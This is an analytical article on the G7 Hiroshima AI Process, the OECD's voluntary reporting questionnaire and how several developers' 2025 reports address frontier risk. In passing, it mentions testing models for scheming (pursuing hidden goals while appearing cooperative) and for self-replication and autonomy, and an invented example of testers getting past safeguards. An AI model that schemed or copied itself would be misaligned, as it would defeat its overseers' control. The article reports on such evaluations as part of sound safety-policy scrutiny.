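# The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework and Japan's commitment on frontier AI risk

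## 2023: Japan's G7 presidency and the code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a G7 initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that began in May 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. Its central product is the Code of Conduct, a list of 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which the G7 leaders issued on 30 October 2023. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish how they apply the code by answering an OECD questionnaire. Japan proposed the HAIP, chaired the negotiations and has promoted the results abroad since. It is less clear whether Japan does so out of lasting concern about the worst things AI could do or mainly as diplomacy that requires little of Japan.

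The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies. The South China Morning Post lists them as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. The group has no founding treaty, permanent staff or power to make law. Each year one member presides, hosts the leaders' summit and shapes the agenda. The G7 often turns to the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) for analysis or follow-up work, and it did so on AI from the start. The OECD is a treaty organisation with a large secretariat in Paris. It compares its members' policies and writes standards that governments mostly follow by choice.

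A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause or enable, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Instead of these terms, the G7 used "advanced AI systems" in the Code of Conduct, meaning the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. The G7 set no threshold of capability or computing power at which a system becomes "advanced".

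### How generative AI reached the Hiroshima summit

The G7 had discussed AI for years. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who chaired the HAIP working group, writes in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024) that Japan proposed talks on guidelines for AI research at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016, during an earlier Japanese presidency. In 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which say that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body for practical projects, followed in 2020.

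All of this predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By the following spring, RTÉ reported, text and image generators were causing both delight and alarm, and artists and writers were suing the makers of these tools, accusing them of taking work without permission. In the week of the Hiroshima summit, OpenAI's chief executive told US lawmakers that regulating AI was essential.

In April 2023, *The AI White Paper* (2023) from Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to engage "actively and strategically" in talks on international AI rules, and to use Japan's G7 presidency to do so. At the end of that month, the G7 (2023) digital ministers met in Japan and agreed to hold discussions on generative AI. On 20 May, in their Hiroshima communiqué, the G7 (2023) leaders told ministers to set up the HAIP through a working group, together with the OECD and GPAI,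 and to hold the discussions by the end of the year.

The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They took the list almost unchanged from their ministers, and it did not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The mandate filled only a few sentences, in a paragraph that also covered the metaverse and quantum computing, though The Hindu wrote that the communiqué gave AI more importance than it had ever had in such a forum.

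### From a disinformation agenda to a list of severe risks

The working group was due to hold its first meeting on 30 May to discuss copyright, disinformation and governance, according to VnExpress' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. Over the summer the OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire about their priorities, and its *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the answers. Disinformation ranked first among the risks, ahead of copyright, privacy and bias, according to testimony to Canada's parliament on openparliament.ca.

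Japan had planned to move faster. The consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) predicted that the September interim report would include a draft code. When the G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September, they instead published ten possible principles and promised that a code would follow (G7, 2023). Even so, they called a code for developers one of the most urgent priorities for global society. Their first draft principle asked developers to take "appropriate safety measures" and consider societal risks before deployment, without naming any particular danger.

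By 30 October that one line had grown into more than a page, with a list of risks that starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The G7 had also added an eleventh item, on data protection and intellectual property. The public G7 statements do not explain where the list of risks came from, but it most likely originated in the United States. The US developer Inflection AI's statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July. If so, the part of the code most directly about frontier risk was shaped more by the US government and the AI companies than by the agenda set at Japan's summit.

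The G7 leaders issued three texts together on 30 October 2023: a short statement, 11 Guiding Principles for developers, and the Code of Conduct, which repeats the principles as actions and adds detail to each (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). Two days later, Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discussed the risks of advanced AI. The G7 leaders had said they looked forward to the summit and had told their ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year (G7, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023).

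The ministers did so on 1 December. The G7 (2023) called the result the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts:

- the OECD's report on generative AI
- the Guiding Principles
- the Code of Conduct
- joint projects, for example on countering disinformation

The ministers extended the Guiding Principles from developers to everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. The leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023). Later accounts sometimes confuse these dates. OECD's *Generative AI Issues*, for example, puts the Hiroshima summit in April, the month of the ministers' meeting.

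### The 11 actions

Action 1 is the longest item in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and the one that matters most for frontier risk. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage of a system's life. They should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release, and developers should document what they did. While testing, they should pay attention "as appropriate" to seven areas:

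- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model making it easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with a reminder that the same skills help defenders
- risks to health and safety, including a system's use of tools, its control of physical equipment and its interference with critical infrastructure
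- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community

The weapons, cyber and self-copying items are plainly about frontier risk, as is much of the health and safety item. The chain reaction item could be too. Far weaker systems can also cause discrimination and disinformation. The G7 did not name loss of human control, and self-replication is the closest item to it. The G7 also did not say what test result should stop a release. The code's introduction declares it unacceptable to develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it leaves developers to decide what counts as substantial.

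The other ten actions address much more ordinary matters. The G7 did not sort them by type of risk, so the last column below is a judgement based on their wording.

| Action | What developers should do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, for example by paying outsiders who report weaknesses | Frontier risk and ordinary harms |
| 3 | Publish reports on the abilities, limits and test results of significant new releases | Frontier risk and ordinary harms |
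| 4 | Share information about incidents and risks with other developers, governments and researchers | Largely frontier risk |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies on risk management and privacy, and train staff in them | Frontier risk and ordinary harms |
| 6 | Protect models and data against intruders and insiders | Largely frontier risk |
| 7 | Watermark AI-generated content or make it recognisable in other ways | Content labelling |
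| 8 | Give priority to research on safety and on reducing risks | Mostly ordinary harms |
| 9 | Build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Social benefit |
| 10 | Help to write international technical standards, and use them | Content labelling, testing and security |
| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Ordinary harms |

Security (action 6) counts as frontier risk because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, can use it without its developer's safeguards. The G7 therefore asked for secure storage, limited access and a programme to detect insider threats. Under action 4, it asked organisations to share information about dangerous capabilities, intended or not, and attempts to get round safeguards.

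Action 8 covers safety research, but its examples are democratic values, human rights, children, intellectual property, privacy, bias, disinformation and climate impacts. A company could do a lot of this research without studying a single severe risk. It could also describe its work on health or education under action 9, which is not about risk. A developer can therefore write at length about the Code of Conduct while saying very little about frontier risk.

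### What "voluntary" meant in 2023

The code is soft law, meaning guidance that no court or regulator can enforce. The leaders called on developers to commit to it, but developers had nothing to sign and no reports to file, and nobody was responsible for checking what they did. In several places the G7 wrote that organisations "commit" to an action, as if they had already agreed, although the text bound none of them.

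Inflection AI said a group of leading developers supported the code, and in December the G7 ministers welcomed such statements and planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to it. But outsiders could not tell from a statement of support whether a company had changed anything. ITU's *AI for Good*, a report by the United Nations telecommunications agency, similarly notes that the approach leaves room for innovation but relies heavily on the willingness of companies and governments.

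G7 members were taking different approaches to AI regulation at home, and the EU was close to passing a binding AI law. For all of them to accept a text within a few months, it had to leave each free to follow its own approach, and the code says that they may. The Government of Japan (2024) acknowledged in its official magazine that somewhat abstract wording had helped people with different views to agree. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI council, told the magazine that including some specific risks at all was "a great achievement". He also thought speed mattered because the technology was moving so fast.

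The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap for developers to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules. It promised to propose monitoring tools to help hold organisations to account, and this promise led to the OECD questionnaire.

### What Japan stood to gain

Japanese officials were open about wanting to lead. Within a week of the summit, the government's expert AI Strategic Council set out its advice in the *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. One basic aim was for Japan to "exercise a leading role in establishing international rules", with the HAIP as a means. The council was at least as interested in growth. It saw AI as a great opportunity for Japan, given the country's shrinking workforce and friendly attitude to robots, and called for a bold strategy "so as not to fall behind". It included guardrails in that strategy on the grounds that people who feel secure will use the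 technology.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, whose home constituency is in Hiroshima, made the same pairing on 9 October at a United Nations internet forum in Kyoto. In his speech (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023), he recalled proposing the HAIP and promised that "we will lead the creation of international rules". He also announced strong support for building and using AI in Japan. The dangers he named were fake images and disinformation.

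The council's list of risks was longer: leaks of personal and confidential data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, problems in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. Only cyberattacks, and perhaps crime, are close to frontier risks. The governing party's white paper had mentioned threats to national security but did not specify them.

Matsuo explained the code's diplomatic appeal to Japan. Japan tends to favour developing and using AI but also works on safety, which puts it between the countries that mainly promote the technology and those that lean towards regulation. A voluntary code suited that position because Japan could offer it to both groups, and take credit for it, without first regulating anyone at home.

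The Government of Japan later described the December framework as the world's first international framework for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The G7 itself described it more narrowly, as the first to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI systems. The G7's description is the fair one, since the OECD had adopted international principles for trustworthy AI four years earlier.

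## 2024 to February 2025: turning the code into an OECD questionnaire

When Italy took over the G7 presidency from Japan in January 2024, developers could declare their support for the Code of Conduct but had nowhere to explain how they applied it. In Trento on 15 March 2024, the G7's technology ministers agreed to introduce "tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct". The agreement appears in *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their declaration. The monitoring would cover only organisations that chose to commit to the code.

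The ministers wanted to make developers more accountable and to find out what effect the code was having. The second aim got little attention afterwards. The OECD, which designed the monitoring tool at the G7's request, did not ask organisations in either of its first two questionnaires what they had changed because of the code.

### The pilot of summer 2024

The OECD had a draft questionnaire within about three months. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI code of conduct reporting framework unveiled for companies* that one of the OECD's working parties on AI saw it on 24 June. Earlier that month, the G7 leaders, meeting in Apulia, Italy, had welcomed the work and promised to develop a "brand" to support the code (G7). The brand later became a public list of the organisations that report.

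Sources give different start dates for the pilot. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by the Italian presidency, gives 9 July. The OECD's page for participants, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct*, and the G7 ministers' statement of 15 October both give 19 July. The later date is almost certainly right, and the date in the summary is probably missing a digit. All three give 6 September as the end date.

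Twenty organisations from ten countries filled in the draft questionnaire and commented on it. Five of the countries belong to the G7: the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany and Canada. The others were Israel, Switzerland, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands. No organisation came from France or from Italy, which was running the project. The participants ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, universities and consultancies that audit AI, so some probably had no advanced AI system of their own to describe. The OECD kept their answers confidential to encourage frankness, so outsiders cannot compare them with what companies later published.

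### What the OECD changed after the pilot

Participants praised the draft for covering AI governance broadly and following the code closely. *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (OECD, 2024) counts their complaints, which were mostly about effort and format. The last column below shows what happened to each request in version 1, the questionnaire the OECD launched in February 2025 and replaced in May 2026.

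| Request | Organisations, out of 20 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | 39 numbered questions, down from 53 |
| Allow more flexible formatting, such as bullet points or links | 13 | Organisations can add links |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No word limits or sample answers |
| Explain key terms | 9 | No definitions in the questionnaire |
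| Align the questions with other voluntary schemes | 6 | Some alignment, but a report does not count as compliance with any other scheme |
| Explain how the OECD will use and share answers | 6 | The OECD publishes them in full |

Four of the six organisations in the last row worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Participants had also suggested different levels of disclosure, including an option to release only aggregate results. The OECD instead told organisations to leave confidential material out and made every report public under the organisation's name, which is why outsiders can examine the company reports.

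The OECD did much less to meet the request for definitions. Participants had found "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents" ambiguous. The final questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, still includes a question about how each organisation defines unreasonable risks, but does not define the term. Two companies can therefore both promise to avoid unreasonable risks while meaning quite different levels of danger.

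The OECD shortened the questionnaire partly by combining questions. In the pilot, it asked separately about measurements of risk, who could report a flaw, and rewards for reporting one. In version 1, it combined all three in question 1e. A company can answer the easiest part at length and skip the rest, and a reader may not notice. The OECD also added questions, including one on the sources of training data.

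Version 1 also omits the list of dangers in action 1 and the pilot questionnaire's first question, which was how an organisation identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1". This change mattered more for frontier risk. The list had appeared three times in the pilot, OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), because the OECD printed the full text of each action above the questions about it.

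None of the 39 questions in version 1 mentions weapons, models that copy themselves, or the use of AI for cyberattacks. The questions cover cybersecurity only as the protection of an organisation's own systems. The OECD did ask by name about bias, privacy, copyright, disinformation and the UN's development goals. A company could write about weapons under a general question on risk, but it could also complete the questionnaire without mentioning them.

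The OECD's summary of the feedback does not mention any request to remove the list. The OECD may have dropped it while cutting repeated text, since most participants wanted less repetition and the same page of text had appeared three times. Still, the resulting questionnaire focused less on frontier risk than either the code or the pilot did.

### The 17 organisations that advised on the design

Some of the companies that would later report had also helped to design the questionnaire. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations in a task force that informed its development:

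- large AI developers and cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI
- other companies: Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, NEC, NTT and OpenText
- research, testing and non-profit bodies: the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French testing laboratory LNE and SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk

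Fourteen of the 17 are companies or parts of companies, and Google appears twice. None is a consumer group or trade union, and SaferAI is the only campaigning or watchdog body. The OECD consulted more widely in the pilot, but by then it had a draft.

There were practical reasons to involve developers. They know which records they keep, which questions make sense to engineers and which answers would reveal security details. The G7 also could not make anyone report, so a questionnaire that developers disliked might have received no answers. When the OECD (2024) announced the pilot, it said that leading AI developers had contributed to the draft.

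The danger is that companies prefer questions they can already answer well. A developer with a published safety policy can easily tell the OECD that it has one. Version 1 of the questionnaire has no direct question about how often a developer's safeguards failed in testing, or which result would make it cancel a release, though answering either could do the developer considerable harm.

That is consistent with companies having softened the questionnaire, but does not prove that they did. The OECD does not say which organisation proposed which question. Developers had also contributed to the pilot draft, which included a question about the severe risks, so their involvement alone cannot explain why that question disappeared. Governments also had reasons to keep the questions mild, since they wanted many companies to take part.

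*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found that fewer than half of the 17 participants in the design had submitted a report. Still, several of the most important developers could at least comment on the questions before the public saw them. Version 1 is therefore better read as questions that developers were prepared to discuss than as a list drawn up by an independent examiner.

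### The launch

The OECD showed the pilot results to G7 members on 18 September 2024. At their October meeting the ministers said they aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year, but the launch slipped to 7 February 2025. The OECD held the launch jointly with the French government, which was about to host an international AI summit in Paris.

Thirteen companies had already pledged to report, according to the OECD (2025). Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). No European or Canadian company was on the list, although Italy had led the work for a year and Canada had just taken over the presidency. Meta and Mistral AI, which had sat on the task force, were also missing. The number of Japanese pledges suggests that the framework mattered more to business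 in Japan than in most other G7 countries, though pledging to fill in a form takes little effort.

### The questions in version 1

The pilot questionnaire had followed the code action by action. For version 1, the OECD regrouped the questions into seven sections, most of which draw on several actions.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code | What the OECD asks about, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
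| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Definitions of risk, testing, outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Responses to test results, protection of model weights, privacy |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Published test results, sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Staff training, records of incidents |
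| 5. Content authentication | 2 | 7, 10 | Watermarks and labels |
| 6. Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Research spending and partnerships |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Digital education, projects for social benefit |

Sections 1 and 2 matter most for frontier risk, along with the questions on test results and incidents in sections 3 and 4. Nearly all the questions are open-ended, so an organisation can write as much or as little as it likes. It can describe a single model, all its products or its general policies. This lets very different organisations use the form, but makes their answers harder to compare.

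The OECD estimated in its instructions that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That leaves about five or six minutes per question, which is too little time for a company to investigate its own practices, so the OECD seems to have expected organisations mainly to describe work they had already done and written down.

### Who may report, and what the OECD checks

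An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries that support the HAIP but fall outside these three groups, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 are EU members, so their organisations may qualify through the EU. China is not among the 13, and the rules have no other route for developers from countries outside the three groups.

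The rules on the OECD's reporting site are stricter about procedure than about content. An organisation must answer every question, confirm that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the whole report. It may also ask for supporting information that it does not publish, or for an extra report between the yearly ones.

OECD staff check three things before publication:

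- that the organisation is based in an eligible country
- that it has answered all the questions
- that links and other supporting materials open

They do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. An organisation that commits to the code and completes the form appears under the HAIP brand with its name, logo and report. The OECD states that this neither endorses the organisation's practices or systems nor certifies that it complies with the code. In a separate disclaimer beside the reports, the OECD adds that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks.

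The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for reasons that include missing the yearly deadline, ignoring a request for more information, knowingly giving false answers and acting in ways that do not match its report. The last two grounds could give the framework some force, because a company would want to avoid being publicly removed. But OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports, so they would probably depend on a journalist, a regulator or a former employee for evidence.

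### A worked example

In action 1 of the code, the G7 calls on developers to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". The closest match in version 1 is question 1b. There the OECD asks what practices an organisation uses "to identify and evaluate risks such as vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". Both answers below are invented. The first comes from an imaginary company, Firm A, that tests its models thoroughly:

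> Before each major release, a team outside the product division tests whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. It runs the tests twice during training and once on the final model. A university laboratory repeats the biological tests. In March the laboratory got past our safeguards in 9 of 150 attempts. We postponed the release by five weeks and changed the safeguards. When the laboratory tested them again, it got past them once.

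The second comes from Firm B, which has a policy document but no regular testing:

> We take a risk-based approach to identifying and evaluating risks throughout the AI lifecycle. Our Responsible AI Policy covers vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. Teams from across the company review risks at appropriate stages and conduct red-teaming as needed. We continually improve our processes in line with international best practice.

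In its answer, Firm A names the dangers it looks for, says who does the testing and when, and describes a case in which a bad result delayed a release. Outsiders could check some of this, for instance by asking the laboratory. Firm B mostly repeats the question. "As needed" could mean every month or never, so its answer would still be true if the company had not tested a model all year.

But the reader cannot tell whether Firm A is telling the truth, or whether its tests were hard enough to find the real dangers, because a careless company with a good writer could produce the same paragraph. The reader also cannot be sure that Firm B's practice is weak, since a company with excellent tests and cautious lawyers might give the same answer. OECD staff would publish both answers, provided the other boxes were filled in and the links worked.

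The pilot questionnaire would have made Firm B's position harder. In it, the OECD provided tick-boxes for red-teaming, independent external tests and quantitative tests, and asked for details of each. Firm B would have had to either leave a box empty or tick it and describe tests it had not run. The firm would also have had the code's list of severe risks in front of it while explaining how it identified them.

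Much of version 1 is even easier for Firm B. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions ask only whether an organisation does something. Asked whether it trains staff in its risk policies, Firm B can say yes and mention an online course. The reviewers also found that, in the actual reports, most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans and trials.

The yearly renewal would give readers one more clue. If Firm A's next report left out the university laboratory, readers could compare the two reports and ask why, whereas Firm B could submit the same four sentences every year.

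## 2025: what the first company reports disclosed

Nineteen organisations had submitted reports when the OECD announced the first batch in April 2025, and OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists them by name. A twentieth, almost certainly the Canadian company TELUS Digital, followed on 28 May, in time for the OECD's September analysis. Five more reported between October and December, bringing the year's total to 25 on the dated list on the OECD's reporting site. A later page, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives 25 as the number of reports in the September analysis, which cannot be right because the last five did not yet exist.

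### Who reported

| Country | Reports | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank |
| United States | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake Research & Education Service |
| Canada | 2 | TELUS, TELUS Digital |
| Germany | 2 | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai |
| Others | 5 | AI21 Labs (Israel), Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania), Milestone (Denmark) |

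More reports came from Japan than from any other country, including the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although the French and Italian governments had promoted the framework. All 13 companies that had pledged in February to report did so. Amazon was the last of them to report, on 31 October, more than six months after the 15 April deadline given in Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

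Most of the first participants to report were very small. MGOIT reported first, eight days after the launch, followed by West Lake, AI21 Labs, Data Privacy and AI, and Fayston, a preparatory school. In a table of 24 reports, Bogen and colleagues class MGOIT, West Lake and Data Privacy and AI as micro-firms, which in OECD statistics usually means fewer than ten employees. The OECD (2025) describes the participants outside the technology and telecoms industries as advisory, research and educational institutions. These institutions could take part because the OECD defined advanced AI broadly, so the participants included a school, which may have sensible rules on AI but does not decide whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

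Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported to the OECD in 2025. All five had published a frontier safety framework, which explains how a developer will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies in total had published one since a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic and G42 did not submit reports, although they too have policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates and was not eligible. The other five and the French developer Mistral AI were eligible but chose not to report. The framework therefore covered most of the best-known American developers, but not Meta or xAI.

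The reports ranged from 9 pages (Data Privacy and AI) to 60 (Microsoft), according to Bogen and colleagues. The nine Japanese reports ran from 10 to 18 pages, Google's to 28 and OpenAI's to 30. Anthropic's was 10 pages, shorter than the Korean school's (14) and MGOIT's (22). These counts include the OECD's own questions, so a 10-page report contains very little text by the company.

### The OECD's analysis of 20 reports

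Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD and called their findings preliminary. The OECD then summarised ten of the findings in a post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, using words such as "many", "most" and "a small number" rather than counts. The journalist Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports differed widely and attributed this partly to the form's loose structure.

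Six of the reports, all titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), make these generalities more concrete. Two come from frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four come from Japanese companies: NTT (telecoms), NEC (IT), SoftBank (a mobile operator that also develops language models) and Preferred Networks (an AI company that designs its own chips).

**Identifying and testing for risk.** The OECD found that organisations combined measurements with expert judgement, and that many used red-teaming or AI-assisted tools. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards. Larger technology companies tended to pay more attention to risks to society and had more advanced ways of testing for them. To classify risks, organisations often drew on the OECD's AI Principles and the EU's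 AI Act. Hersey also noticed the emphasis on EU law, which was strong even in Japan, where NTT and SoftBank both based their risk classes partly on the Act.

**Security.** Organisations described layers of protection that included testing in secure environments, releasing systems gradually, filtering training data and checking outputs. Many used standard cybersecurity methods such as penetration tests, in which a company has specialists try to break into its systems. A few were studying the security problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. OpenAI wrote that only staff whose jobs require it can access unreleased model weights, and that an independent auditor reviews its security at least once a year. SoftBank answered "We have one" when asked whether it had a programme to detect insider threats.

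Companies that sell to consumers usually published model or system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies that supply other businesses disclosed most of this information in contracts. The Japanese reports fit this second pattern. Preferred Networks wrote that test results are "not disclosed unless required by contract", NEC reported to each customer separately, and NTT had not yet published its own transparency report.

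Preferred Networks, however, was more open than OpenAI about training data. It linked to a blog post and research papers on the data behind its PLaMo 100B model, whereas OpenAI gives only high-level information about its sources because of trade secrets.

The OECD noted dedicated teams, board oversight, plans for responding to incidents and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". These six reports show little sign of that willingness. SoftBank wrote that it had not had any incidents, and Preferred Networks wrote that it had had none involving advanced AI systems. NEC does not share incidents publicly, and NTT planned to share cases within its own group. OpenAI described how it records and reviews incidents and listed its published reports on people misusing its models, but it did not describe a failure of one of its own systems.

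The OECD's questionnaire did not define "incident", so a company could truthfully report none even if its chatbot gave harmful answers every week. The yes-or-no question about whether organisations use incident reports to help identify risks was even less informative, because all six companies answered yes.

A narrow question about whether companies reward outsiders who report weaknesses produced much more useful answers. OpenAI offers rewards, Anthropic referred readers to a page about its own scheme, and all four Japanese companies answered that they had none. These answers are among the few that allow a direct comparison of the six companies, and they show that companies would admit to a gap when the OECD asked about a specific practice.

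**Labelling AI content.** Most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design. Fewer used technical methods such as watermarks, and those trying them were mainly larger companies. OpenAI attaches signed data about origin to images and videos from several of its models, and puts an inaudible watermark in audio from its voice system. NTT said it does not routinely label text because doing so "may affect the user experience". It addresses labelling in service agreements instead.

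The OECD concluded that investment in AI safety was growing, including in work on cybersecurity, bias and fairness. The reports are weak evidence of growth because there was no earlier round to compare them with. None of the six companies reported how much it spent on safety research.

Some answers in this part of the form look hurried. OpenAI answered the OECD's question about joint projects on AI safety and tools for evaluating risk by referring to an earlier answer about labelling AI content, even though it had described relevant work with outside testers elsewhere in its report. NEC gave the same list of six items, mostly datasets and tools for detecting bias or false information, in answer to three questions, including one about increasing the benefits of AI to society and the environment.

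On social benefit, organisations wrote about health, education, accessibility and climate projects. OpenAI covered the subject at length, describing a farming assistant in India, a learning app in Kenya and a mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone and Ghana. Such projects may do a lot of good, but they don't help readers judge how the company controls its most dangerous models.

Participants also asked the OECD for clearer guidance, a shared glossary, more structured answers and separate versions of the form for developers and deployers. They suggested updating it yearly to cover new risks, including those from AI agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could penalize companies for being honest. This concern has some merit, since Preferred Networks admitted that it was only considering red-teaming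 for its language models, and it might have ranked below a company that hid the same gap with vaguer wording. But customers and regulators still need to compare companies, and the OECD's summary is little help because it doesn't attribute practices to named companies.

### Six reports compared on frontier risk

The table below sets out what each company wrote in the report itself. Documents behind links do not count.

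| Company | Severe risks named | Capability threshold | Outside tests of its models | Figures about testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological and cyber attacks; model autonomy | "High" and "Critical" levels | Government institutes, METR, Apollo, hired experts | Size of one red-teaming effort |
| Anthropic | None | None, though it names its policy | Refers to its website | None |
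| NTT | None | None | Sought for language models used by the public | None |
| NEC | None | None | Security checks of generative AI | How often it scans servers |
| SoftBank | None | None | None described | None |
| Preferred Networks | None | None | Planned | None |

OpenAI is the only one of the six to name any of the dangers at the top of the G7's list in action 1. It pays attention to a model's "ability to assist with cyber or chemical and biological attacks", and it tests for risks from autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act on its own. It is also the only one to explain what happens when a model reaches a threshold. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks" before OpenAI can release it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards before OpenAI can develop it further.

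This is much more specific than a promise to manage risk responsibly, but OpenAI does not explain in the report what a model must be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical", or how it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Readers have to look for both in its other documents. The report is clearer about who makes these judgments. A group of senior company leaders reviews the tests and safeguards before a launch and makes recommendations to management, and a board committee oversees decisions about risk.

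OpenAI's report named its outside testers and gave examples of their work. METR had tested the o1 model's ability to work autonomously and do AI research. Apollo, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had tested o1 for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The American and British government AI safety institutes had also worked with OpenAI. OpenAI reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it keeps control over what the public sees.

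The figures concern GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested versions of it over several months. That is a substantial effort, and someone could check it, but the figures only measure how much testing OpenAI arranged. They don't show how often the testers got past the safeguards or whether the results delayed the release. The model was also nearly a year old by then, and OpenAI had since released several others, including o1 and GPT-4.5.

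NTT and SoftBank instead start their risk assessments from the AI's intended use. NTT sorts its AI projects into three classes, "unacceptable (prohibited), high, and limited", and SoftBank uses four, "Prohibited, High, Mid, and Low". SoftBank pays particular attention to sectors such as finance, energy and healthcare, and also considers a service's number of users and revenue.

Classifying by use works for many ordinary harms but works badly for frontier risk. An error in a medical tool is likely to matter more than the same error in a travel guide, so it makes sense to check the medical tool more carefully. But if a model contains enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous virus, that knowledge is there whether the company sells it as a medical tool or a travel guide, and a criminal will ignore the intended use. A capability threshold is meant to address this problem, because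 the developer tests what the model can do before considering which product it will go into.

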